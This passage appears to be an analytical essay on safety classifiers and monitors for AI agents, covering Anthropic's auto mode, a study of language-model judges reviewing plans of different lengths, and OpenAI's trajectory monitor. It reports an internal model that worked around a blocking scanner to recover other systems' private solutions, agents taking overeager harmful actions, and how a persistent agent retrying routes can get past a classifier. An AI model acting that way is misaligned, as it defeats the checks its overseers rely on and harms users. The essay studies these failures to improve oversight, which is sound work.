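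This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the actions were different. Many of Anthropic's cases probably looked dangerous in themselves, like changes to a live database. In the outside test, a forbidden action could differ from a permitted one only in whether the user intended it. A language model did the initial labelling, with human checks, and some labels on these ambiguous tasks are presumably debatable.

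In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the company's research suggests auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions than having users approve each step. The comparison is useful, but Anthropic drew its sample only from sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged, so the study leaves out any harm the pipeline missed.

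### Whether more context helps

If single actions are ambiguous, an obvious remedy is to show the checker several at once. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, tested this with six language models as judges. They took correct plans for a retail customer service agent and changed one action in each, for example so that it cancelled a different customer's order. The judge then received either the correct or the altered version, with the action in question at the end of a series of one to eight planned steps. Han and colleagues scored each judge by

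*J* = share of altered plans rejected − share of correct plans rejected,

which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell the plans apart. The table gives the results for their main judge and for the best of the six. The rejection rates are percentages.

| Planned actions reviewed | Llama 3.3 70B, altered plans rejected | Llama 3.3 70B, correct plans rejected | *J* | Claude Opus 4.8, altered plans rejected | Claude Opus 4.8, correct plans rejected | *J* |
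|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5 | 41.9 | 0.35 | 98.5 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 79.5 | 19.4 | 0.60 | 100 | 19.4 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 89.5 | 54.8 | 0.35 | 100 | 32.3 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 91.5 | 80.6 | 0.11 | 100 | 74.2 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 97.0 | 93.5 | 0.04 | 100 | 100 | 0.00 |

As reviews got longer, the judges became more inclined to reject any plan, and with eight actions Claude rejected every one. Measuring only the altered plans would therefore make longer reviews look safer. All six judges did best with one or two actions, both on the retail test and on a second set of tasks involving several apps. The retail test had only 31 correct plans, so Claude's 3.2% rejection rate on them represents a single mistake. On the app tasks, which had 200 correct plans, Claude rejected 31% of them even when it reviewed one action at a time.

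The cause was mostly missing information, since a judge reviewing an eight-step plan in advance can't tell what the first seven steps would return. When Han and colleagues supplied those results for the retail plans, Llama's rejections of correct eight-step plans fell from 93.5% to 29.0%, and *J* rose from 0.04 to 0.49. Supplying them for the app tasks removed only 38% of the increase in false rejections. The study is therefore good evidence against approving long plans in advance, but not against a monitor that reviews an agent's actions and their results afterward.

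OpenAI uses a monitor that reviews the whole course of a model's work and can pause the session and alert the user. The company adopted this design after an internal model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked the first attempt, the model worked around it and told the user it was doing so. Each step could pass as acceptable on its own.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and that the misses were of low severity, but it gives no miss rate or false alarm rate. One miss was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it hadn't timed out, so the low severity rating may reflect luck as much as the monitor's performance. OpenAI had also trained the model to remember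 instructions better over long tasks, and found that this kept it aligned for longer. The monitor alone therefore can't be credited with the absence of serious incidents in the weeks after OpenAI restored access.

### Widening the remit

Defenders of classifiers can reply that a developer can widen a classifier's remit. They can also rightly say that a classifier can stop a harmful action whatever its motive. A classifier that blocks the deletion of a live database doesn't need to establish whether the agent was malicious, careless or misinformed. Anthropic's classifier caught about 83% of real overeager actions, which a classifier for weapons questions would not cover.

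Widening the classifier's remit works less well. The outside test of auto mode suggests that performance can collapse when harm depends on what the user authorised, which no general list of rules can specify. If a persistent agent tries five different routes, each with an independent 17% chance of passing the classifier, at least one will pass 61% of the time, unless the system pauses the agent after the first block. Some harms, such as a misleading report to the user or flattery in place of honest advice, involve no distinct action.

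A developer could train a checker to judge all of this, and there may be good reasons to do so, since a checker has no task of its own to finish. But the checker would need a broad understanding of what users want and of what harms other people, and teaching it that would amount to alignment training in a second network.

How often the guarded model misbehaves determines how much the checker has to catch. Suppose a checker missed 17% of attacks like those in the institute's simulation, whichever model carried them out. Completed attacks would then fall to about 5% of runs for Astra and 1% for Sol. OpenAI is widely deploying monitors for misaligned behaviour but still calls alignment the "primary lever". The replacement version of the claim would rely on a helpful-only model, and nobody has published the corresponding attack rate for one.
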